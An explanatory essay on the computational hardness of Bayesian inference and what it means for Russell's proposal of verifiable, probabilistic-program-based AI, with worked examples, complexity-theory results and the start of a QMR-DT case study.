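# The intractability of Bayesian inference as an obstacle to well-founded AI

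## The proposal for well-founded AI and the inference problem inside it

Bayesian inference calculates how probable each possible explanation of some data is, given a model of how such data arise. A medical model, for instance, might include how common each disease is and how often it produces each symptom. Inference then works back from a patient's symptoms to the diseases that could have caused them. Some researchers want to build general-purpose AI on explicit models of this kind because a person can read such a model and know what every part of it stands for, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Writing the model is often easier than working out what it implies about a particular set of observations, which can take more computing time than is available.

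### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls his version of the idea "well-founded" AI. In *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview for AI2050, the fellowship programme that supports the work, he said that people should have a rigorous understanding of how such AI works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, gives a more technical definition. Well-founded systems build on "a rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", and an analyst can derive the properties of the whole agent from its well-defined components and how they fit together. A semantic substrate is a layer of representation in which every symbol has a stated meaning, as in logic or a probability model.

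In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) wants people to be able to analyse an AI system as they analyse a nuclear power plant or an aeroplane, so that it is safe by construction. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the same hope as a "componentized architecture", in which people prove guarantees about each component and then combine them according to how the components connect.

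Russell proposes to build AI from probabilistic programs, which are programs with random choices in them that one treats as models of the world instead of simply running. His 2015 article *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives a toy example in a few lines of code that roll three six-sided dice. Given that the total is 13, one can ask how probable it is that the second die is even. Of the 216 possible outcomes, 21 total 13, and the second die is even in 12 of those, so the answer is 12/21, or about 0.57. The programmer only has to describe how the dice behave, and a general-purpose inference routine computes the answer. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) claims that probabilistic programming languages can efficiently represent any probability model that any other formalism can represent. He adds that "in principle, at least" nobody needs to derive a new algorithm for a new subject.

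Russell objects to trained networks mainly because people understand so little about them. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the Senate that they are black boxes because, although anyone can look inside, what they find is largely impossible to understand. For example, changing a few pixels in a way humans can't see makes standard image classifiers put a picture in whatever category an attacker wants. An average human player, using an unusual but legal style, can beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. Nobody had found these weaknesses beforehand by examining the networks. Russell argues that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that a system is safe before they release it, which requires a system they can reason about.

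The 2022 essay adds reasons for well-founded AI that have less to do with safety. A designer can improve a knowledge-based system by telling it a fact, whereas a network would need more training data. Prior knowledge lets a system generalise from a handful of cases. Some representations are also much more compact than others. The rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic (the logic of objects and relations), about 100,000 pages in propositional logic (which has no objects, only true-or-false statements), and 10^38 pages in the language of finite automata. People need not write the models by hand. Russell points out that science is itself a modular body of well-defined representations and that people learned it from data. He also gives deep learning an important role in connecting the system to raw perception, so well-founded AI in his sense may well contain networks. In the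 same essay he expected the field to swing back towards such systems within a decade, but the leading systems of 2026 are still large trained networks.

AI2050's *Stuart Russell* describes Russell's own project as a combination of probabilistic programming languages, a theory of component-based agents, and formal verification (the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), and calls it an "alternative bet to modern deep learning". Whether the project can succeed depends a good deal on the inference routine assumed in the dice example.

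### Bayes' rule and the evidence term

*Unifying Logic and Probability* shows the whole calculation using a small example that Russell credits to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most associated with bringing probability into AI. A house has a burglar alarm. The probability of a burglary is 0.003 and that of an earthquake is 0.002, and neither affects the other. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if both happen, 0.8 if there is only a burglary, 0.4 if there is only an earthquake, and 0.01 if there is neither. The problem is to calculate the probability of a burglary given that the alarm has sounded.

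Burglary and earthquake are the latent variables, the quantities that nobody observes and that one has to infer. The alarm is the data. For each combination of latent values the model gives a joint probability, the probability of that combination and the alarm together (for continuous quantities, a joint density):

| Burglary | Earthquake | Calculation | Joint probability with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
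| yes | yes | 0.003 × 0.002 × 0.9 | 0.0000054 |
| yes | no | 0.003 × 0.998 × 0.8 | 0.0023952 |
| no | yes | 0.997 × 0.002 × 0.4 | 0.0007976 |
| no | no | 0.997 × 0.998 × 0.01 | 0.0099501 |

Bayes' rule says that the posterior, the probability of the latent values once the data are in, equals the joint probability divided by the total probability of the data:

P(latent | data) = P(latent, data) / P(data)

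The two rows with a burglary add up to 0.0024006, and all four rows add up to 0.0131483. The posterior probability of a burglary is therefore 0.0024006 / 0.0131483, or about 0.18. The alarm makes a burglary about sixty times more probable, but a false alarm is still the most likely explanation.

The denominator, P(data), is called the evidence, and it causes most of the difficulty. Each row of the table takes two multiplications, but the evidence is a sum over every row, and each additional yes-or-no latent variable doubles the number of rows. With n such variables, the sum has 2^n terms. For n = 10 that is 1,024 terms, which a computer can add easily. For n = 100 it is about 1.27 × 10^30, and a machine that added a billion terms a second would need roughly 40 trillion years. With continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no closed-form solution.

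A hundred variables is not many. Russell's article extends the alarm model to an unknown number of houses, with one to three regions and up to four houses in each. Even this toy model has 317,680,374 possible worlds with non-zero probability.

Comparing two explanations is easier, because the evidence is the denominator for both and cancels. A burglary alone is about three times as probable as an earthquake alone, since 0.0023952 is about three times 0.0007976. Several of the methods below rely on this cancellation.

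### Ways of computing a posterior

Exact inference means computing posterior probabilities with no approximation error. It doesn't always require summing all 2^n terms, because the structure of a model often allows a shortcut. Suppose a region has 99 houses, each with its own possible burglary and its own alarm, all exposed to the same possible earthquake. The model has 100 latent variables, but the houses are independent once we fix whether the earthquake happened, so we can sum over the burglary in each house separately. With two values for each burglary and two for the earthquake, the 99 houses require 396 small terms. If all 99 alarms sound, the houses are interchangeable, and four terms plus a 99th power are enough. Methods that exploit such symmetry are called lifted inference. Whether a shortcut exists depends on how the variables connect, and theorists have proved that the general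 problem is hard.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, replaces the sum with a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. In a common version, the walk starts at some combination, such as no burglary and no earthquake. The algorithm proposes to flip a randomly chosen variable and divides the joint probability of the new combination by that of the old one. The walk moves if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio. For a move from "neither" to "burglary alone", the ratio is 0.0023952 / 0.0099501, or about 0.24. The algorithm never has to compute the probability of the evidence. As the walk gets longer, the share of steps spent at combinations with a burglary approaches 0.18. *Unifying Logic and Probability* calls MCMC the most general method of approximate inference. The number of steps before the samples reflect the posterior, called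 the mixing time, depends heavily on the numbers in the model.

Variational inference turns the sum into an optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member, q, that lies closest to the posterior. For a hundred yes-or-no variables the simplest family treats them all as independent, so that q has 100 adjustable numbers where a complete table would need 2^100 − 1. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, under q, of log [q(z) / P(z | x)], where z stands for the latent values and x for the data. It contains the posterior, which is the thing nobody has, but a rearrangement gets round that:

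log P(x) = (average under q of log [P(x, z) / q(z)]) + (divergence of q from the posterior)

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising the first term on the right, which requires only the joint density, lowers the divergence by the same amount. Because a divergence is never negative, that first term is also a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence, which is why it is called a "variational bound".

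Importance weights correct samples that come from the wrong distribution. Suppose one draws combinations of burglary and earthquake by tossing two fair coins, so that each of the four comes up a quarter of the time, whatever its true probability. One then gives each sample a weight equal to its joint probability divided by the probability of proposing it. The weight is about 0.0398 for "neither" and about 0.0096 for "burglary alone". The average weight estimates the evidence, and the share of the total weight that falls on burglaries estimates the posterior. Sequential Monte Carlo applies such weights in stages to a whole population of samples. AI2050 lists a 2023 paper, co-authored by Russell, that uses probabilistic programs as the proposals for sequential Monte Carlo.

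Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. One runs the model forwards many times, and each run yields latent values and the data they produced. A million runs of the alarm model give about 13,100 alarms, about 2,400 of them with a burglary. One then trains a neural network on the simulated pairs to take any data and output a distribution over the latent values. The network's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the values that occurred. The true posterior has the best average score, so training pushes the network towards it. Afterwards each new query takes a single pass through the network. Some systems skip the latent values and train the network to output a prediction directly.

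### What inference costs in practice

In the 2015 article, Russell says that exact inference is "usually infeasible" for the networks that result from writing out a model of objects and relations in full. MCMC scales better, but he says generic inference "remains too slow" for BLOG, a language that he and his students designed for such models, and for its relatives. Most real applications need a special-purpose proposal distribution, which means that an expert has to work out how the random walk should choose its next step in that one model. This weakens the promise that nobody would need new algorithms for a new subject. The first version of NET-VISA, a system that detects nuclear tests, took only minutes to write as a probabilistic program, but the system runs on an inference algorithm made specially for it.

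The article lists remedies. Compilers that generate code for one particular model had made BLOG more than 100 times faster, specialized chips were expected to add further constant-factor speed-ups, and a library of ready-made samplers might cover most users' programs. These remedies are useful, but when the number of terms in a sum doubles with each added variable, a hundredfold speed-up allows only six more variables in the same time. Russell concluded that inference and learning "remain the major bottlenecks".

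Pedro Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik, who work on combining logic with statistical learning, objected in a letter to Communications of the ACM, which had published the article, that researchers had developed many efficient algorithms for generic inference, including lifted ones. Russell replied that this would be excellent news for computer science, since the problems in question subsume the Halting Problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in every case. The two sides were partly addressing different claims, since the critics had algorithms that run fast on many models and Russell was talking about algorithms that would run fast on all of them. The difference matters to someone who wants to build one general-purpose system and give assurances about it, because after deployment the system may encounter models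 on which its inference is slow.

### The dilemma

Russell's aims and his remarks on cost, put side by side, make an awkward argument:

1. Assurance about a system requires that its answers follow from the model its designers understand.
2. For models rich enough to describe the world, exact answers are out of computational reach.
3. Approximate answers may not follow from the model.
4. Nobody understands the workings of a neural network that supplies approximate answers quickly.

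If all of this is true, designers must choose between a system too slow to use and one whose answers they cannot vouch for. Using a neural network to speed up inference would then bring back the black box that the explicit model was supposed to replace.

People who want guarantees mostly share premise 1. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Such a guarantee is of little use if the system acts on probabilities that differ by an unknown amount from those the world model implies. Guarantees about the system's other components do not make up for a missing guarantee about its inference routine.

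Read strictly, though, the premise demands too much precision. A householder who calls the police whenever the probability of a burglary exceeds 0.05 can decide from a proof that it lies between 0.1 and 0.3, without knowing the exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by accepting a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, where no proof is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing resources grow. MCMC offers roughly this kind of convergence, but that is little help when a system has to act after a thousand steps, and this is where premise 3 matters.

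Premise 2 holds for models in general but not for many particular ones, including the 99 houses model. A designer can keep inference tractable by limiting what the model can express, and how much that hurts depends on the task.

Premise 4 looks the weakest, and Russell's own work suggests why. In the 2024 talk he also describes "formal oracles", systems in which the AI only chooses which mathematically correct step to take next. The AI can be completely opaque, because every available step is valid and the output therefore follows from the input. AlphaGo, the Go program, similarly divides the work between a conventional search through possible moves and networks that pick the promising branches. In inference, a network would propose latent values and the explicit model would score each one with an importance weight, which can be computed without understanding how the network works.

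The analogy is limited because a finished proof is correct however its steps were found, while a finite batch of weighted samples comes with no certificate of accuracy. If the network never proposes a burglary, the weights will not reveal the omission, and theorists have shown that checking an approximate posterior is also hard in general. Some proposals still rely on networks much more heavily. According to 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would assign probabilities to hypotheses about the world while keeping the architectures of ordinary language models.

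### Three meanings of "understood"

Much of the argument turns on the word "understand", which runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same system.

The parts of the alarm model have known meanings. For example, 0.003 is the probability of a burglary, and a criminologist could dispute it. A network trained from end to end usually has no such number.

A person can state and check the reason for each step of an MCMC run, though nobody would check every step of a million-step run. A pass through a trained network is equally well-defined arithmetic, but people can rarely say what the intermediate numbers represent.

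Does anyone know how far the answer is from the correct one, meaning the one the model implies? That answer may not be true of the world. If burglaries are really ten times as common as the model assumes, 0.18 is still the correct answer to the inference problem, but it is a poor guide to how likely a burglary is.

After an MCMC run of a thousand steps on a large model, there may be no way to determine how wrong the answer is, even though the parts have known meanings and anyone can follow the computation. For a neural network trained on the two-variable alarm model, the error can be calculated exactly because the table above gives the correct answer, even if nobody understands how the network works. For larger models, where no exact answer is available for comparison, a common substitute is to test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and long-run frequencies. For example,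 among all the simulated cases in which the network outputs 0.18, a burglary should occur in 18 per cent. This test only measures average behaviour, so a network can pass it and still be badly wrong about a particular case.

The distinction also matters for formal verification. *Provably safe systems* (2023) lists verifying probabilistic programs as a challenge problem, with proofs that learning and inference ran correctly on specified data. A proof that a program runs MCMC correctly would not show whether a thousand steps were enough. That requires a proved bound on the probability itself, which is another of the paper's challenge problems.

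## Proofs that computing, approximating and checking a posterior are hard

The model of 99 houses had a shortcut that reduced an enormous sum to a few hundred terms. Results in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, show that some models almost certainly have no such shortcut. The proofs also cover methods that give only approximate answers, such as sampling and neural networks.

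### Bayesian networks and two kinds of hardness

Most of the theorems concern Bayesian networks. In these networks, an arrow runs to each variable from each of its parents, the variables that directly influence it, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The joint probability of a complete set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. The alarm model is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from burglary and earthquake to alarm.

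Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments.

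A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for everything in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe that none exists. This assumption is written P ≠ NP, and the hardness results for Bayesian networks depend on it or on related assumptions. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that theorists believe #P to be much harder than NP, because a fast method for a #P-hard problem would also solve a whole hierarchy of problems above NP.

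### Cooper's reduction

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof works because a Bayesian network can encode any satisfiability problem. Take this formula:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

It has three clauses, and all three must hold. The eight possible assignments turn out as follows:

| A | B | C | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
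| false | false | false | A or B |
| false | false | true | A or B |
| false | true | false | none |
| false | true | true | not B or not C |
| true | false | false | not A or C |
| true | false | true | none |
| true | true | false | not A or C |
| true | true | true | not B or not C |

The network for this formula represents each of A, B and C as a fair coin, with heads for true. Each clause gets its own variable, whose parents are the coins in that clause and whose table contains only zeros and ones. Another variable is true when the first two clauses are both true, and a final one is true when that variable and the third clause are both true. Combining the clauses in a chain keeps the tables small, whereas a single variable with m clauses as parents would need a table of 2^m rows.

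The last variable in the chain is true exactly when the formula is. Two of the eight equally likely assignments satisfy the formula, so this variable is true with probability 0.25. The probability would be zero only if no assignment satisfied the formula, so computing it also decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Multiplying it by 2^n, the total number of assignments (here 8), gives the number of solutions. Building the network takes about as long as writing out the formula, so an efficient algorithm for exact inference would also decide satisfiability and count solutions efficiently.

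Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If a formula contains no "not", setting every variable to true always satisfies it. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable, even when the clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times. Suppose an engineer models a plant as many overlapping requirements of the form "pump 1 or pump 2 must work". The plant can run, because every requirement is met when all the pumps work. Computing the probability that it will run, given how often each pump fails, is a counting problem of Roth's kind. Moving from logic to probability to handle uncertainty can therefore make an easy problem hard.

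Difficulty also depends on the exact query. If all clauses in a formula are short, a linear-time algorithm can decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy it, but counting the satisfying assignments exactly is still #P-hard.

### Why rough answers are hard too

Few users need an exact posterior. Theorists measure the error in an estimate of a probability p in two ways. An estimate has absolute error at most ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε, and relative error at most ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). For the burglary posterior of 0.18, an absolute error of 0.05 allows anything from 0.13 to 0.23, and a relative error of 0.5 allows anything from 0.12 to 0.27. The difference matters most for rare events. If p is 2^−100, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 2^−100, but it does not satisfy any finite bound on relative error.

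This is why a relative guarantee is hard to get even before observing any data. An estimate with that guarantee would show whether a probability is exactly zero, and by Cooper's argument that decides satisfiability. An absolute guarantee takes little computation. One runs the network forwards repeatedly, tossing the coins and filling in the other variables, and records how often the event occurs. About 740 runs give an estimate within 0.05 of the true probability with at least 95 per cent confidence, however many variables there are.

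Conditioning on data removes this easy option. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below 1/2 for conditional probabilities. Always answering 0.5 keeps the error to at most 1/2, so the theorem means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better result on every network. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, points out that the proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents for each variable. If an efficient randomised algorithm could achieve errors below 1/2 with high probability, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm, which theorists also think very unlikely.

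The reason is that a routine with errors as large as 0.49 can still be used to solve a formula. In the network for the example above, conditioned on the formula being true, the probability that A is true is 0.5, since A is true in one of the two solutions. Suppose the routine returns 0.6. Its error is at most 0.49, so the correct probability is more than zero and some solution has A true. Fixing A as true simplifies the formula to "C" and "not B or not C". The only remaining solution has B false, so the correct probability that B is true is 0, the routine returns at most 0.49, and B must be false. For C the correct probability is 1, the routine returns at least 0.51, and C must be true. This gives the solution A true, B false, C true. If the first estimate had been 0.3, the same steps would have found the other solution.

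For a formula with n variables, the method queries the estimator n times. If the formula has no solution, the estimator conditions on an impossible event and may return anything, but a quick check of the finished assignment shows that it does not satisfy the formula. Even a very crude estimator would therefore solve satisfiability if it were reliable.

This limits how much it helps to ask for less precision. The householder deciding whether to call the police needed only an interval as rough as 0.1 to 0.3, but no efficient algorithm can supply even that for every model. An interval from 0 to 1 is always correct, but it would not help the householder. The slides *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees* note that confusing 0.546780 with 0.546781 may be fine while confusing 0.01 with 0.96 typically is not, and that research on probabilistic reasoning has emphasized scale more than guarantees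 of accuracy. According to *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, several relaxed forms of counting that practitioners adopt in the hope of combining speed with guarantees are also computationally hard.

Training a neural network in advance on a single fixed model does not avoid the theorem, because one model can contain every formula of a given size. With 100 variables, there are 1,293,600 possible clauses of three different variables, each variable appearing with or without a "not". The model can include a switch that turns each clause on or off, with the observed data setting the switches. A neural network of manageable size that answered every query to this model with an error below 1/2 would be a compact device for solving every such formula. Theorists doubt that such devices exist for large numbers of variables, even with unlimited time to build them. If they are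 right, an amortized system of manageable size must have an error of at least 1/2 on some queries to such a model, but the argument does not identify which ones.

### Models whose structure makes inference easy

The best-understood way to make exact inference easy is to limit how the variables connect. An algorithm called variable elimination sums out one variable at a time. Each removal leaves a table over the variables linked to the removed one, where two parents of the same variable also count as linked. The amount of computation depends on the size of these tables, which depends on the order of removal. A network's treewidth is the number of variables in the largest table left under the best order.

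In the 99 houses model, removing one burglary leaves a table over that house's alarm and the earthquake. No table needs more than two variables, so the treewidth is 2 and would still be 2 with a million houses. In a model of an image where each pixel interacts with its four neighbours, the treewidth grows with the image. A 10 × 10 grid has treewidth 10 and needs tables of about a thousand entries, but a 100 × 100 grid has treewidth 100 and needs tables of about 10^30 entries. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) therefore recommends checking the treewidth before giving up on exact answers, since the treewidth limits them, rather than the number of variables. Its examples include genetic linkage analysis, which studies how genes are inherited together.

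Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published an exact algorithm in 1988 that takes time proportional to the size of the network when treewidth is low. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) notes that various other exact algorithms have followed, and that their running time still depends largely on treewidth.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that no inference algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time when the treewidth is unbounded. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and holds that the time needed to solve logical formulas with three-part clauses grows exponentially with the number of variables.

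The proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables so that certain pairs of variables have compatible values. Dániel Marx had already shown that this problem is hard when the treewidth is large. The worked example has four variables with three possible values each and four constraints. In the corresponding network, each variable takes a random value, each constraint becomes a true-or-false variable, and a chain of "and" variables combines the constraints. Three of the 81 combinations satisfy all four constraints, so the last variable in the chain is true with probability 1/27.

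The chain had to be built without raising the treewidth much, since otherwise Marx's theorem could not be used. Joining all the constraints at a single variable would have raised it greatly, as would combining them in pairs, and then combining the pairs, without regard to how the constraints connect. The chain instead follows the structure of the original problem, which adds at most 3 to the treewidth. A fast inference algorithm for networks of high treewidth would therefore also solve constraint problems of high treewidth quickly, which Marx's theorem rules out.

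Their result still allows fast algorithms for special families of networks, such as those that can be drawn without crossing lines. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) considered such families for two-valued variables and found none with unbounded treewidth in which inference takes time polynomial in the treewidth. Both results assume worst-case numbers in the tables, so a designer who needs a densely connected model can still try to restrict the numbers.

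### Near-deterministic rules

In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) note that approximation is hard for networks whose conditional probabilities may be arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without such extreme probabilities, they found a randomised algorithm that guarantees a small relative error in polynomial time.

Huggins explains what counts as extreme. Each value of each variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all settings of its parents, and the network's local variance bound is the largest ratio of the highest to the lowest. In the alarm model, the probability that the alarm sounds ranges from 0.01 to 0.9, so the bound is 90. In Cooper's network, a clause can have probability 0 or 1, so the ratio is infinite. Trouble arises when the parents can move a probability from almost zero to something substantial, not merely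 when an event is rare. A burglary has a probability of only 0.003, but nothing in the model changes that number, so its ratio is 1.

The algorithm also needs a limit on the number of observations, which Kwisthout includes and Huggins leaves out. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard for any error below 1/2 and any local variance bound above 1, so even very weak dependencies can make it hard. Importance weights give some idea of why. Suppose a sampler runs the network forwards with the observed variables fixed at their observed values, and weights each run by the probability of those values given their parents. With a bound of 4, a single observation can make one run's weight four times another's. Five observations can make it 1,024 times as large, and fifty about 10^30 times. A few runs may then carry almost all the weight, and the sampler may never produce them.

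More data can also make inference easier. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, analysed a random walk whose running time depends on the combined strength of all the dependencies. Dagum and Horvitz, in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, point out that observing variables reduces this combined strength, because a parent whose value is known no longer makes its children vary. But the guaranteed running time can still be very long. In the version that Dagum and Horvitz use, the combined strength is a product in which each variable contributes the square of a ratio measuring how strongly it depends on its parents, and the running time grows with the fourth power of that product. Twenty unobserved variables, each with a ratio of 2, give a product of about 10^12, which is then raised to the fourth power.

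Near-deterministic rules also slow down MCMC. In the table of eight assignments, the two solutions differ in all three variables. A walk that starts at one solution and changes one variable at a time can never leave it, because every neighbouring assignment has posterior probability zero. With softer rules, which give a satisfied clause probability 0.999 of being reported as true and a failed clause probability 0.001, the walk leaves a solution about once in a thousand steps. In larger problems the gaps between solutions can be far wider.

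Much of what people want to tell a knowledge-based system consists of near-deterministic rules. A chess piece cannot move to a square that its own side occupies, a person cannot be in two places at once, and a program does what its code specifies. Russell wants representations that can state such facts in one line, but the 1997 guarantee does not cover models that contain them. Huggins concludes more generally that determinism is "the enemy". A designer can make the rules noisier to speed up inference, but the system then computes the posterior of a model that the designer believes is less accurate.

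### Models for which no algorithm exists

Algorithms exist for all the problems so far, but they take too long. When a model contains continuous quantities, there may be no algorithm at all. A distribution is computable if a program can draw samples from it to any desired accuracy, and the most expressive probabilistic programming languages can describe all such distributions. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a computable distribution over two quantities for which no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

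For yes-or-no data, a conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities. An exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a length of 0.7310582… metres, has probability zero, so the ratio is 0/0 and conditional probability needs a more elaborate definition. Ackerman and colleagues exploited this to encode the Halting Problem in a model.

A simplified version starts with a computer program and a fair coin toss. The model generates a number between 0 and 1, one random binary digit at a time, while running the program one step per digit. If the program stops at step h, digit h records the coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and the later digits are again random. Anyone can sample from this model, because the first hundred digits require only a hundred steps of the program. Suppose someone observes the entire number and asks for the probability of heads. If the program stops, one of the digits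 records the coin and the answer is 0 or 1. If the program runs forever, the number contains no information about the coin and the answer is 1/2. A routine that could answer to within 0.2 for every program could therefore decide which programs stop, and no algorithm can do that.

Russell had replied to his critics that general inference subsumes the Halting Problem, and this theorem proves a similar claim for models with only a couple of variables. Ackerman and colleagues built a second example in which the posterior changes smoothly with the data everywhere but is still uncomputable.

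Measurement error does help if it is random and independent, because it blurs the distant digits of the observed number. A program that stops after a billion steps then has almost no effect on the data, so one can compute the posterior to any given accuracy after running the program for a limited time. Ackerman and colleagues proved that conditioning is computable in general when the error is independent of everything else and has a bounded, computable density. They also proved this, under suitable conditions, for discrete data and for models with a computable conditional density.

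Real instruments have noise, so this theorem is a weaker objection to well-founded AI than the NP-hardness results. Huang, Morrisett and Spitters (2018), in *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, conclude that a fully general language cannot support conditioning for every model it can express, but that the cases where it fails do not arise in practice. To guarantee that every query has a computable answer, designers still have to restrict the language or the observations it allows, and even then computing the answer may take too long to be practical.

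### Checking an answer

In general, one cannot quickly check whether a computed posterior is correct, so failures of inference can go undetected. Satisfiability is easier in this respect, because one can quickly check a proposed solution.

Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each a fair coin, and an observation has probability 1 if the formula is true and 2^−200 if it is false. If the formula has no solution, the observation carries no information and the posterior is still a hundred fair coins. If it has exactly one solution, that solution has almost all the posterior probability, because the other assignments together are only about 2^−100 times as probable. A random walk of a billion steps has a chance of roughly one in 10^21 of finding that solution, so its samples would almost certainly look the same in both cases. A test based only on the samples therefore cannot establish whether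 they represent the posterior. A test that also uses the model would have to determine whether the formula has a solution, which is essentially as hard as satisfiability in general.

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that it is computationally hard to tell from a description of a Markov chain whether it is close to its long-run distribution after t steps or still far from it after several times as many. This remains hard for chains that are guaranteed to converge quickly. Practitioners use convergence diagnostics, such as comparing several walks from different starting points, which can reveal that a walk has not converged but cannot establish in general that it has. *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (2020) reports that the computational complexity of most MCMC methods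 is still an open question, and that people sometimes call them black boxes, partly because they lack a theoretical test of convergence. Russell applied the same label to neural networks, although anyone can explain each step of an MCMC method.

Another way to check an approximation would be to measure its distance from the correct distribution. A common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Computing it exactly is hard even for two complete Bayesian networks with no hidden variables. Suppose we add an output variable to Cooper's network that is true exactly when the formula is true, then build a second network that is identical except that its output is always false. The two networks differ only when the formula is true, so their distance is the fraction of assignments that satisfy it, 0.25 in the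 example. Computing the distance therefore amounts to counting solutions, and deciding whether two networks differ at all is NP-hard.

This distance is easy to estimate roughly. One draws complete sets of values from the first network, computes the probability p that the first network gives each set and the probability q that the second gives it, and averages 1 − q/p, counting negative values as zero. Again, about 740 draws are enough for an absolute error of 0.05. Using the same method on an approximate posterior would require either samples from the correct posterior or its exact probabilities, including the evidence term, and having either would make the approximation unnecessary.

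### From the worst case to practice

All these theorems concern the worst case. Kwisthout and de Campos (2015), in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, state that NP-hardness means, "no more, no less", that we cannot hope for a polynomial-time algorithm that solves all instances. Networks built for practical uses such as medicine are not designed to encode logic puzzles, and they may have low treewidth, no extreme probabilities, or some other helpful feature that theorists have not named. Dagum and Horvitz accepted the hardness results but argued that they do not invalidate research on faster inference. People have applied Bayesian methods successfully across science and engineering, and Ackerman and colleagues think theory should explain that success.

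This reply is right about many individual models, and it refutes the argument that Cooper's theorem means a particular system must fail. It is less convincing as a general claim that hard cases are rare. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* cites a theorem about graphs with randomly placed links. Once the number of links exceeds a certain multiple of the number of variables, the treewidth almost surely grows in proportion to the number of variables. Exact methods are therefore impractical for a typical graph of this kind. Real models are not random graphs, so the theorem reveals little about them, but it shows that hard structures can arise without anyone designing them to be hard.

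Cryptography gives a stronger example. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, even for randomly chosen inputs. A short probabilistic program can pick a random string and apply such a function to it. As Ackerman and colleagues note, inferring the string from the result is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Inference is therefore hard even for the program's typical outputs, and much of the world's computer security depends on this difficulty. A system whose model of the world includes encrypted messages contains problems like this, although it would seldom need to solve them.

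The argument from practice also depends on knowing which queries the system will face. Researchers who analyse one data set with one model can test their method on similar cases and adjust it when it fails. A general-purpose system would have to combine knowledge in ways its designers did not foresee, condition on whatever sensor data it receives, and answer queries it generates while planning. Many planning queries are constraint problems, such as whether any schedule meets a list of requirements. Adversaries can also choose inputs to make the system fail, just as people searched for the odd playing styles that beat the Go programs.

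Designers can still get guarantees for some queries. Before the computation starts, they can use any elimination order to find an upper limit on the treewidth, and so on the computation an exact answer needs. They can also read the local variance bound from a network's tables and count the observations. A system could use these tests to give guaranteed answers to the queries that pass, and either decline the rest or mark its answers to them as unverified. Its usefulness would depend on how many of the important queries pass. The theorems don't determine this, so designers would have to measure it for each application.

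## Medical diagnosis with QMR-DT: exact sums, variational bounds and an early neural shortcut

QMR-DT is a Bayesian network for medical diagnosis that covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, which include symptoms, test results and facts from a patient's history. Researchers at Stanford derived it from Quick Medical Reference (QMR), one of the largest medical expert systems of the 1980s, by replacing its rules of thumb with probabilities. It is close to the kind of model Russell wants, since every number in it is a claim that a doctor could dispute. But its variables are far too densely connected for general exact methods. Researchers have tried exact sums, variational bounds and sampling on QMR-DT, and have tried a neural network on a close imitation of it.

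### Diseases, findings and the noisy-OR rule

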